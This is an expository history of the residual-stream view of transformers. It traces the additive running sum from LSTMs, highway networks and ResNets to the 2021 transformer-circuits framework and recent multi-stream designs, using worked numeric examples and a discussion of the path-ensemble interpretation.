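# Where the residual-stream view of transformers came from

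## What a transformer computes and what the 2021 paper said about it

The residual-stream view describes the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current large language models. In this view, a transformer keeps one running list of numbers for each word of its input, and every layer works by adding to the numbers in that list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made the description popular. It is a long web article from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published on 22 December 2021. They worked in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what a trained network computes, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. The article is still the usual reference for the idea, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field,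 cites it when introducing the stream. Most of the ideas behind the view are older, though, and it takes some care to work out which of them the article drew on.

### One token through the network

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. That transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series keep only the decoder. A decoder-only transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each position, scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones.

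To process the last token of the input "the cat sat on the", a transformer first looks up the token's vector in the embedding, a table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The vector's length is the width of the model. It was 512 in the original transformer and 768 to 1,600 in the four sizes of GPT-2 that Radford, Wu and colleagues trained in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. *Transformers for software engineers*, a walk-through on Made of Bugs by Nelson Elhage, the 2021 paper's first author, gives 12,288 for GPT-3. Both occurrences of "the" start from the same table entry, so the model also needs information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding. The models in the 2021 paper feed position into the attention computation only.

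The vector then passes through a stack of blocks (96 in GPT-3), each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (MLP).

An attention layer, the only step that moves information between positions, consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at the last position by a learned matrix to get a short query vector. Two other matrices turn the vector at every position so far into a key and a value. The head scores each position by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key, then dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The grid of these weights for all pairs of positions is the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values using the weights, and a last matrix expands the result to the full width of the model. If a head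 puts 0.9 of its weight on "cat", its output at the final "the" is mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "cat".

The feed-forward layer processes each position's vector separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries. Each neuron takes the dot product of the vector with its own input weights and applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the resulting number, and the layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors.

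Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it received. A residual connection, which Vaswani and colleagues took over from image-recognition networks, adds the layer's output to its input, so that x becomes x + F(x). After L blocks the vector at a position is therefore

x_final = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

This running sum, one vector per token, is the residual stream. Researchers say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result back. After the last layer, the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns the final vector into scores called logits. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with that vector. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

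The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which was introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016) and helps to keep training stable. It subtracts a vector's mean from each entry, divides by the vector's standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Its position determines whether the stream is really a sum. In the original transformer, each sub-layer's output is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), so everything accumulated so far is rescaled after every addition, twelve times in the six-layer encoder. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls this arrangement Post-LN and lists BERT, the Google model at the centre of much early interpretability work, as another example. In GPT-2, Radford and colleagues moved normalisation to the input of each sub-block and added one more near the end. In that layout, normalisation changes only the copy of the stream that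 a layer reads, so the stream itself remains a sum.

Reading from the stream is still not quite linear, because normalisation divides each vector by a standard deviation that depends on the vector itself. Elhage and colleagues handle this by splitting normalisation into parts. Subtracting the average is a fixed linear map, and the learned scale and offset can be folded into neighbouring weights. This leaves one multiplier per vector, which changes the size of contributions but not their direction. They concede that this makes it hard to compare the sizes of contributions that pass through different layers. Normalisation seems dispensable after training, at least in small models. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can remove it from every GPT-2 model, and that the prediction loss of the largest rises by only 0.03.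 Because those models were retrained, the result does not establish how good the linear approximation is in an unmodified model.

### A worked example

The arithmetic of a very small transformer fits in a few lines. In this example, the residual stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has three words ("mat", "dog" and "ran"), and there is one attention head followed by one feed-forward neuron. The example omits normalisation, which in two dimensions would turn nearly every vector into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before the learned scale and offset.

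At the last position, the embedding is (1, 0). The head adds (1, 2), making the stream (2, 2). The neuron has input weights (0, ½), so its dot product with the stream is 1. ReLU leaves that unchanged, so the neuron adds its output vector, (−1, 1), once. The final stream vector is (1, 3).

Let the unembedding rows be (1, 1) for "mat", (2, −1) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "ran". The logits are then 1 + 3 = 4 for "mat", 2 − 3 = −1 for "dog" and 0 + 3 = 3 for "ran". Applying the same rows to each piece of the stream separately gives this:

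| Piece of the stream | Vector | mat | dog | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention head | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Feed-forward neuron | (−1, 1) | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Sum | (1, 3) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The columns add up to the logits exactly. This holds for any numbers, because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each term and then adding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out the identity for a full-size model, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the embedding. The identity holds only for logits. Softmax turns logits of 4, −1 and 3 into probabilities of about 73%, 0.5% and 27%, which do not split into a share for each component.

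The table can also mislead because each row records only a component's direct effect on the logits and leaves out its effect through later components. The head's entry under "dog" is zero, for example, but the head lowers the score of "dog" by 3 through the neuron. If we delete the head, the stream is still (1, 0) when it reaches the neuron. Its dot product with (0, ½) is then 0, so the neuron adds nothing and "dog" finishes on 2 instead of −1.

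### Five claims

Elhage and colleagues drew general points of this kind from the architecture. Five of them have ancestors in earlier work:

1. The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.
2. Layers communicate only through the stream. Whatever an early layer computes can reach a later one only as something added to that sum.
3. The computation expands into paths, each of which passes through some layers or heads and skips the rest. Two layers give four paths: through neither, through the first alone, through the second alone, and through both.
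4. One can read a component's output as an effect on the vocabulary scores, as in the table above, because the unembedding is linear.
5. A head's choice of where to look is separable from what it moves. The query and key matrices fix the attention pattern, while the value and output matrices fix what a position contributes once the head attends to it.

The 2021 paper says of its conceptual points, "We don't intend to claim that any of these points are necessarily novel", and adds that many appear in other papers, implicitly or explicitly. It does not specify there which points appear in which papers.

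In any standard transformer that normalises at the input of each layer, the wiring makes the stream a sum and the only channel between layers. Barez and colleagues derive the sum by substituting each layer's update into the next, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the channel claim as a formal proposition. Both set normalisation aside. The expansion into paths applies less widely. It is exact where layers are linear, and the 2021 paper works it out mainly for toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. In such a model, freezing the attention patterns at their observed values makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. This fails when feed-forward layers are included, because they are nonlinear. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called omitting them a major weakness of their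 work.

Some recent models also depart from the single sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that use "hyper-connections", in which the model carries several parallel streams and a learned matrix mixes them at every layer. The final state is still a sum of contributions, but each is multiplied by the mixing matrices of all the layers after it. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream model of this type with 781 million parameters. They note that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not apply directly to models with several.

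### Resemblance, credit and influence

Resemblance alone does not show that an earlier text is a source for one of the five claims. It is weaker evidence than usual here because the algebra is so short. Anyone who writes a layer as x + F(x) and substitutes one layer into the next will arrive at claim 1.

Two descriptions of the transformer can be very similar without one borrowing from the other. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick (2025) describes working out for himself that attention heads are independent and additive, that their four matrices combine in pairs into two, and that the whole transformer is a running sum. He thought he might have made a big discovery, then found that the 2021 paper had all of it and went further. He says he started from a newer variant of attention and had ignored repeated advice to read Chris Olah, one of the 2021 authors. Without his account, a historian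 comparing the two texts would probably have guessed that he had borrowed from the paper.

An acknowledged source is one that the later authors name. Naming it shows that they knew the work by the time they published and thought it relevant, but not when they found it or whether their own work would have been different without it. Elhage and colleagues name the logit lens, a 2020 method by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist that applies the unembedding to intermediate stream vectors. They say it explores the same linear structure that they exploit, but they don't say that they began from it.

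Credit from third parties is even less direct evidence of influence. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) describe the residual-stream view as "popularized by" the 2021 paper and credit nostalgebraist in a footnote with originally introducing it. Both statements may be right, but neither shows that the blog post shaped the paper.

A missing citation proves little about whether authors knew of earlier work. Barez and colleagues recall that researchers in language processing and computer vision asked related questions about the insides of networks, sometimes with similar techniques, but that people often treated the two as separate lines of research. In those conditions, authors can easily repeat an idea they have never seen, or one they half-remember but can't trace to its source.

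Demonstrating influence requires a record that the earlier work changed the later one, such as a statement by an author, a dated draft, correspondence or reused code. The 2021 paper contains one such record. According to its statement of contributions, Nelson Elhage found evidence of neurons that perform "memory management" in the stream, for instance by clearing information that earlier layers had written there, and this finding informed the description of the stream as a communication channel. That part of claim 2 therefore has a documented cause, which is the team's own experiments at Anthropic.

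## Additive pathways from LSTMs to residual networks

In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues trace the architecture of networks with a residual stream to "early work by the Schmidhuber group", meaning the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and his collaborators. They name two of the group's designs, the LSTM and the highway network, and then the residual networks (ResNets) of image recognition. These networks add to a running state, which helped their designers train them over long sequences or through many layers.

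### Adding over time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and applies the same weights at every step. Training it requires an error signal, which measures how much a change in a unit's activity at an earlier step would affect the final error. Each step back multiplies this signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's nonlinear function. The slope of the logistic sigmoid, a common choice in the 1990s, never exceeds 0.25, so the signal shrinks exponentially along any route with weights below 4. If the product of weight and slope is larger than one at each step, the signal grows exponentially.

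In *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber set the factor to exactly 1. Their memory cell is a linear unit that feeds back into itself with a fixed weight of 1.0:

s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) · g(t)

Here g(t) is the new input after a squashing function, and i(t) is the input gate, a learned multiplier that controls how much of that input enters the state. The state starts at zero, so it always equals the sum of the gated inputs so far. This is claim 1 with time steps in place of layers. An output gate controls when the state affects the rest of the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber describe the gates as controlling "write operations" and "read operations", the same metaphor that Elhage and colleagues use for layers. Anyone who thinks of a state as memory could choose those words, so they are little evidence of influence beyond what the footnote already acknowledges.

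The 1997 LSTM cell could remove stored content only by adding its negative. In *Learning to Forget* (2000), Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins pointed out that on a continual stream of input the state might grow indefinitely until the network broke down. They added a forget gate, which multiplies the old state before each addition so that older contributions can fade. The original LSTM resembles the residual stream more closely than the version with the forget gate does, because transformer layers can also remove information from the stream only by writing its negative. The "memory management" neurons of the 2021 paper appear to do this.

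### Adding over depth

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber moved the idea from time to depth in *Highway Networks* (2015). An ordinary layer replaces its input x with H(x). A highway layer mixes the two:

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

The transform gate T(x) has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vector. Where it is near 0, the layer passes the entry through, and where it is near 1, the layer replaces it. Srivastava and colleagues credit the LSTM for the gating. Following earlier work on the forget gate, they also started training with negative gate biases, so that layers initially carried most of their input forward. Highway networks with 100 layers then trained about as easily as those with 10, while ordinary networks got much worse with depth. Plots of the activity inside trained 50-layer networks show vertical stripes, because most entries stayed constant over many layers.

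Each layer of a highway network scales down what came before it by an amount that depends on the input, so the network's state is still not a plain sum. An entry that passes through ten layers with T = 0.1 keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original value.

The gates disappeared in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The Microsoft researchers started from a puzzle. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an ordinary 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), and it did worse on its training data too. Yet the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and let its extra layers do nothing. They suspected that "do nothing" is hard to learn for a stack of nonlinear layers, so they made it the default:

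y = x + F(x)

If a block does best by passing its input on unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer residual network.

How much highway networks influenced ResNets is less clear than the 2021 footnote might suggest. Kaiming He and colleagues call highway networks concurrent work, although the highway paper had appeared seven months earlier, and they also cite much older uses of shortcut connections. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber show that a ResNet is a highway network with both multipliers fixed at 1, and that both designs match a simplified LSTM unrolled over time. Their algebra is correct, but they had invented highway networks, and the algebra doesn't show that ResNets were derived from them. Starting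 from neuroscience, Liao and Poggio show in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) that a shallow recurrent network is exactly equivalent to a very deep ResNet whose layers share their weights.

### The identity-mapping equation

The ResNet team wrote out the sum itself in March 2016. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), they consider blocks that add F to an untouched copy of the input and do nothing further to the result. Substituting one block into the next gives, for any shallow block l and deeper block L,

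x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1})

where each F has its own weights. Setting l to 0 makes a deep feature, in their words, "the summation of the outputs of all preceding residual functions", plus x₀. The terms match those of claim 1 as follows:

| 2016 equation | Claim 1 | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| x₀, the features from the first convolution | The token's embedding | x₀ comes from patches of pixels; the embedding comes from a lookup table |
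| F(x_i), the output of two or three convolutions | The output of one attention or feed-forward layer | A convolution combines neighbouring positions with fixed weights; attention weights depend on the input |
| x_L, the features at depth L | The residual stream at that depth | The vision sum breaks wherever the network changes resolution; a transformer's stream keeps one width |

The breaks in the last row occur in only a few blocks. He and colleagues count two in their networks for CIFAR (a set of small labelled images) and three in those for ImageNet. In these blocks, a projection can replace the plain copy. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) makes the same contrast, saying that a ResNet's shortcuts periodically change the basis in which it represents features, while a transformer keeps the basis of its embedding throughout.

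Claim 1 was therefore in print, as an equation and in words, more than five years before the 2021 paper. He et al. used the equation to study training. Differentiating the sum gives an error signal at block l equal to the signal at block L times (1 + a term that passes through the layers in between). The 1 carries the signal directly back to block l, so it is unlikely to vanish even when the weights are tiny. They did not examine the terms of the sum separately to see what each block contributes to the output.

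"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" also tested shortcuts that do more than copy their input. If each shortcut multiplies its input by a constant λ, the sum acquires products of λs, which explode or vanish with depth. In a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, plain copying gave 6.61% error. Halving both the shortcut and the residual branch F gave 12.35%, and using a projection on every shortcut gave 12.22%. Highway-style gates gave 8.70% after a search for the best initial bias.

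### Nonlinearities on the stream

Elhage and colleagues call the transformer's "completely linear" residual stream very unusual. They note in a footnote that even ResNets have nonlinear functions either on the stream or wherever a layer accesses it. The original ResNet has them on the stream, and the pre-activation ResNet has them where layers access it.

The 2015 design applies a ReLU after every addition, so the stream itself passes through a nonlinearity. Suppose one entry is 2 and the next two blocks contribute −3 and +1. Plain addition would give 0, but the ReLU changes the intermediate −1 to 0, so the entry ends at 1. In 2016 He and colleagues found that this clipping did little harm at 164 layers, because training settles on weights that rarely push the sum below zero. At about 1,000 layers, clipping was more frequent and slowed training badly.

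"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" introduced the pre-activation design, which moves the ReLU and batch normalisation (a rescaling based on averages over many training images) to the start of each block. Both then act only on the copy that the block reads and don't change the running sum. With this design, the error of a 1,001-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.61% to 4.92%. GPT-2 similarly places layer normalisation at the start of each block, where it doesn't change the transformer's running sum.

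In a pre-activation ResNet, claim 1 holds exactly between changes of resolution, so the transformer differs in how its layers read the sum. A transformer layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so one can multiply an earlier layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix to get the "virtual weights" that connect them directly. In a pre-activation ResNet, a ReLU comes between the two matrices, which prevents this. Elhage and colleagues also note that one can rotate a transformer's stream and adjust the weights to compensate, but this doesn't work in a pre-activation ResNet because ReLU acts on each entry of the stream separately. Claim 4, about reading each component as an effect on the output scores, fails too because the network applies one more ReLU after its last addition.

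The footnote is slightly too favourable to transformers on normalisation. Batch normalisation uses fixed averages after training, so one can fold it completely into neighbouring weights, as Elhage and colleagues themselves say. Layer normalisation can't be completely folded in this way because its divisor depends on the input.

### Iterative refinement

By late 2016, researchers also knew that deleting almost any single layer from a trained ResNet barely hurt its performance, which is strange if each layer builds a new level of abstraction for the next one to use. One explanation treats the network as a collection of short paths. Greff and colleagues proposed another, in which the blocks between two changes of resolution all estimate the same features, and each improves on the estimate it receives.

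They made this precise by requiring that the difference between a block's features and their final values average zero over many inputs. They ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last stage consistently underestimated its final values. An average of zero is a weak test, though, because a block could write something entirely new into a feature and still pass if the additions cancelled out across images.

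Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, linked refinement to the training objective. If a block's output F is small, adding it to the state changes the loss by approximately the dot product of F with the loss gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training should therefore push each block's output to point against the gradient. In four residual networks on CIFAR-10, they found a negative cosine between the two for every block, most strongly for the later ones. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its size and deleting them sharply reduced accuracy, while most later blocks made small adjustments whose removal did little damage.

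In another experiment, they attached the classifier after each block of the last stage and found that accuracy rose gradually. Three years later, the logit lens did something similar with a language model's unembedding. They also looked at images near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, and found that the next block corrected a large share of them.

Refinement is a finding about how trained networks use an additive pathway, and none of the five claims depends on it. Elhage and colleagues describe another possible use of the pathway, in which layers store unrelated information in separate subspaces for particular later layers to read.

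### The phrase "residual stream"

The name "residual stream" is also older than the 2021 paper. In *Resnet in Resnet* (March 2016), Targ, Almeida and Lyman split each layer into a "residual stream" with shortcut connections and a "transient stream" without them. They worried that a ResNet accumulates features from every level because learning to subtract old ones is hard, and the transient stream let the network discard information. Their residual stream passes through a ReLU at every layer, so it isn't a plain sum.

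The second use is closer. In *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes*, Pohlen, Hermans and colleagues (2016) built a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph. Its "pooling stream" shrinks the image to recognise objects, and its "residual stream" stays at full resolution to track their edges. Pohlen and colleagues compute the residual stream by "adding successive residuals" and reproduce He and colleagues' unrolled sum for it, so the phrase and the equation of claim 1 appeared together in November 2016.

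No documented link connects either paper to the 2021 usage. Elhage and colleagues introduce the term as "what we call the 'residual stream'" and cite neither paper there. They prefer it to "embedding", a common name for the same vectors, because it stresses the residual structure and because the vector at one token often carries information about other tokens. Both vision papers use "stream" to distinguish one of two parallel pathways, but a standard transformer has no such pair. Elhage and colleagues seem more likely to have coined the term independently than to have borrowed it. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) has since applied the phrase to an ordinary image classifier.

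### Designs that widen or replace the sum

Hyper-connections, the design with several parallel streams, date from 2024. *xHC* (2026) writes the update for a state X with one row per stream as

X_{l+1} = A_l X_l + b_l F(c_l X_l)

The weights c_l combine the streams into one input for the layer, b_l distributes the layer's output across the streams, and the matrix A_l mixes the streams with each other. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) notes that the larger state adds little computation because the layer keeps its ordinary width. If the mixing matrices are unconstrained, their products over many layers can amplify or suppress the signal, much as the products of λ did in 2016.

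DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) restores stability by requiring that the mixing matrices have no negative entries and that every row and column sum to one. The company's V4 models use this method, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model that uses a modified version with four streams. Under this restriction, part of claim 1 still holds. If two streams hold 2 and 0 in some entry, a matrix with 0.9 on its diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere turns them into 1.8 and 0.2, which still total 2. The total over all streams is therefore a running sum in which each layer's output counts in proportion to its combined write weights, although the individual streams still need the more complicated formula.

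In 2026, the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI proposed Attention Residuals, which abandon the running sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the team objected to "dilution" in the standard stream, which adds every output with equal weight. As the stream grows with depth, each layer's share of it shrinks. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the new design, in which the model stores the embedding and every layer's output separately. Each layer receives its own weighted average of them, with weights from a softmax. A version that uses fewer resources sums the outputs within blocks of layers and averages over the block totals.

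For these models, claim 1 becomes a weighted sum, with different weights for each component that reads it. Claim 2, that layers communicate only through the stream, must be revised because layers now communicate through several mixed streams in one case and a store of past outputs in the other. In a standard transformer, information persists until a layer cancels it. With Attention Residuals, one layer can give an earlier output almost no weight and a later layer can still retrieve it. The mixing weights also become extra factors in the path expansion of claim 3 and the effects on vocabulary scores of claim 4. These weights generally depend on the input, so making an attention-only model linear would require freezing them along with the attention patterns.

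Claim 5 still holds without change inside each attention head, where separate matrices determine which positions the head attends to and what information it moves, but it does not hold for the new attention across layers. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) observes that in attention across layers, the same stored vector determines its own weight and supplies the content, so a layer cannot change what it passes to later layers without also changing how strongly they attend to it.

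## Residual networks as collections of paths (2016)

In He and colleagues' unrolled equation, the final state of a ResNet is a sum with one term per block. Each term depends on all the earlier blocks, because the input to block 30 includes whatever the first 29 blocks added. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) expanded each block's input in the same way until only the network's original input was left. They proposed viewing a ResNet as a collection of many paths instead of a single very deep network. This is claim 3, applied to image classifiers five years before the 2021 paper. The algebra supports the claim less well for a ResNet than for an attention-only transformer, because every ResNet block is nonlinear.

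### Unravelling three blocks

Take three blocks with residual functions f₁, f₂ and f₃, where each block adds its function's output to the state it receives. The output is

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Replacing y₂ with y₁ + f₂(y₁) in both places gives

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

and replacing y₁ with y₀ + f₁(y₀) in all four places gives

y₃ = [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

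The input y₀ now appears eight times, and each appearance is the start of one path. The first y₀ skips every block. Another y₀ is inside an f₁ that is directly inside f₃, so its path goes through blocks 1 and 3 and skips block 2. Veit and colleagues call this expansion the "unraveled view" and label each path with a binary code that has a 1 for every block the path enters, so the path through blocks 1 and 3 is 101.

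Adding a block doubles the number of paths, since every existing path can either enter the new block or skip it. A network of n blocks therefore has 2ⁿ paths, and one with 54 blocks has about 18 quadrillion. A conventional three-layer network without shortcuts computes f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))) and has only one path at the level of layers. Veit and colleagues point out that following individual neurons also splits a conventional network into paths, but those paths all have the same length.

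Paths through a residual network vary in length, measured by the number of blocks they go through. In a network of n blocks, the number of paths of length k is the binomial coefficient "n choose k", so three blocks give one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. A 110-layer ResNet has 54 blocks, each with two convolutional layers. The mean path length is 27 blocks, more than 95% of paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks, and only one goes through all 54. A typical path is therefore only about 55 layers deep.

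### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested whether the paths depend on one another. They trained a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then damaged it and measured its errors without retraining. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer version of VGG, an image network without shortcuts, and gave all its layers 128 channels so they could remove any one of them.

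Removing any layer of the VGG network reduced it to guessing, which on ten classes means about 90% error. In the ResNet, removing a block's residual function but keeping its shortcut made no noticeable difference for most blocks and a modest one for the blocks that reduce the image's resolution. This deletion leaves 2⁵³ of the ResNet's 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output, while deleting a VGG layer removes that network's only path. A 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet, gave similar results, although its resolution-changing blocks mattered more.

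The deletion test was not entirely new. Greff and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Srivastava's group that had already found the same resilience in highway networks. Some residual networks also fail the test. Jastrzębski and colleagues found two that needed their first blocks. Those two had only one convolution outside the residual blocks, while the two networks they found to be more resilient had three. They suggest that the early blocks had to do work that the extra convolutions do in a standard ResNet.

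Next, Veit and colleagues deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rate rose smoothly with the number of deletions, as it does when one removes members from an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are averaged. Ten deletions roughly tripled the error rate, from about 6% for an intact network of this design to around 20%, though Veit and colleagues describe this damage as slight. After twenty deletions, the network had deteriorated badly.

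Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths, or 1/1,024. The paper gives the fraction as roughly 10⁻⁶, which is too small by a factor of about a thousand and makes the remaining accuracy look more surprising than it is.

In the last of these experiments, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks and measured the disorder with Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 when the order is unchanged. Error again rose smoothly as disorder increased. Reordering is a harsher test than deletion because it destroys some paths and also creates others that the network never used in training. But as Greff and colleagues note, only blocks of the same dimensions can be swapped, so each block still operated at the resolution it was trained for.

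### Which paths carry the gradient

The second half of the paper is about training, when a ResNet's error signal also travels back along paths. Veit and colleagues measured how much of the signal arrives by paths of each length. They fed a batch of images forward through the whole trained network. On the way back, they picked k blocks at random and sent the signal only through the residual functions of those blocks and only through the shortcuts of the others. They recorded the size of the gradient that reached the input, and took 1,000 such measurements for each k.

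The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Multiplying the gradient per path by the number of paths of each length, which peaks at 27 blocks, gave an estimate of the total gradient for each length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

A simple model shows why the peak is so far below 27. If each block on a path shrinks the signal to a quarter of its size, the total signal from paths of length k is proportional to (54 choose k) × (1/4)ᵏ. This has the shape of another binomial distribution, with a mean of 54 × 1/5, or about 11 blocks, and nearly all of its mass lies between 5 and 17.

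Veit and colleagues conclude that ResNets avoid the vanishing-gradient problem by providing short paths on which the gradient has little chance to vanish, rather than by carrying it through their full depth. This fits the derivative that He and colleagues had worked out, in which the 1 stands for the path that skips every residual block. However, the estimate doesn't account for the fact that contributions from different paths can cancel. It multiplies the number of paths by an average gradient size, which adds up magnitudes, whereas the true gradient is a sum of vectors.

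They then ran a training test in which they trained only 23 randomly chosen blocks out of the 54 on each batch, so that path lengths centred on 11.5 blocks and matched the range that had carried the gradient. The error rate was 5.96% with this method and 6.10% with full training, a difference that was not statistically significant. The procedure closely resembles stochastic depth, an existing method that skips random blocks during training. The result is good evidence that training can do without the long paths, but it does not show what those paths contribute when a fully trained network classifies an image.

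Path lengths may also explain the deletion results, because a long path is more likely to contain a deleted block. When d of a network's n blocks are deleted, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is (n − d choose x) / (n choose x). After ten deletions from 54 blocks, 34% of the paths with 5 blocks survive, compared with 8% of those with 11 and 0.04% of those with 27. If the network depends mostly on short paths, it can lose 99.9% of all its paths and still keep enough of the short ones to work.

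### The nonlinearity objection

All of this counting treats paths as separate things that the network adds together. For two blocks, that would mean

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀))

A residual network with two blocks computes y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)). This equals the sum over separate paths, y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)), if f₂(a + b) = f₂(a) + f₂(b), which holds for a linear function but not in general for a block that contains a ReLU.

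Suppose the input is 3 and the first block's output is −2, so the second block receives 1. The table compares a linear second block, f₂(y) = y, with a ReLU.

| Path | Linear second block | ReLU second block |
|---|---|---|
| Through neither block | 3 | 3 |
| Through block 1 only | −2 | −2 |
| Through block 2 only | 3 | 3 |
| Through both blocks | −2 | 0 |
| Sum of the four paths | 2 | 4 |
| What the network computes | 2 | 2 |

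With the ReLU, the sum of the paths is twice the true output. The path through block 2 alone is counted as 3, but the second block adds only 1 in the intact network. Deleting block 1 raises the output by 4, to 3 + 3 = 6, although the two paths that disappear sum to −2, so removing them should raise it by only 2. Therefore, although y₀ appears eight times in the nested three-block formula, the formula generally can't be split into a sum of eight terms.

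Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) published this objection within months, in *Wider or Deeper*. They argued that a ResNet with n blocks combines n + 1 sub-networks, one for the input and one for each block's output, so the number of sub-networks grows linearly with depth, not exponentially. But they accepted the finding about gradients and designed a network around it. They reasoned that if the signal gets through only about 17 blocks, a deeper network can't train all its blocks together. They therefore built a wider network with 17 blocks, and it outperformed a 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

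Reviewer 4 had raised the same point before publication, writing in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016) that the unravelled view is mathematically accurate only when the residual functions are linear. Reviewer 1 adds that the forward formula for three blocks combines four models at best, but the gradient is a sum over exponentially many paths. Differentiating a chain of blocks gives a product of factors (1 + fᵢ′), where fᵢ′ is the matrix of slopes of block i at the input it actually received. A product of n such factors expands exactly into a sum of 2ⁿ terms. The gradient experiment therefore has a firmer mathematical basis than the picture of the forward computation. The terms are still not independent, because the slopes of block i depend on its input, which all the earlier blocks jointly determine.

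The same method makes the path expansion partly valid for the forward pass. In the example, the ReLU receives 1, so it is on. Holding it on makes it the linear function f₂(y) = y, and the four paths then add up to the right answer, as the table's middle column shows. The 2021 framework similarly makes the attention-only transformer linear by freezing its attention patterns. In both cases, the expansion is exact only for the input that determined the switches or patterns.

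A more recent attempt to put the ensemble view on a mathematical footing comes from Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*. They multiply every residual function by a constant λ and expand the network in powers of it:

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher

The first sum has one term for each block, and the second has one for each pair of blocks with i before j. There are at least "n choose k" terms of order k, and "n choose k" is also the number of paths through exactly k blocks. A two-block term applies the derivative of the later block, taken at the original input, to the output of the earlier one, whereas a path suggests the composition Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)). Dherin and Munn say that higher orders are much harder to interpret because they involve all the higher derivatives of the blocks.

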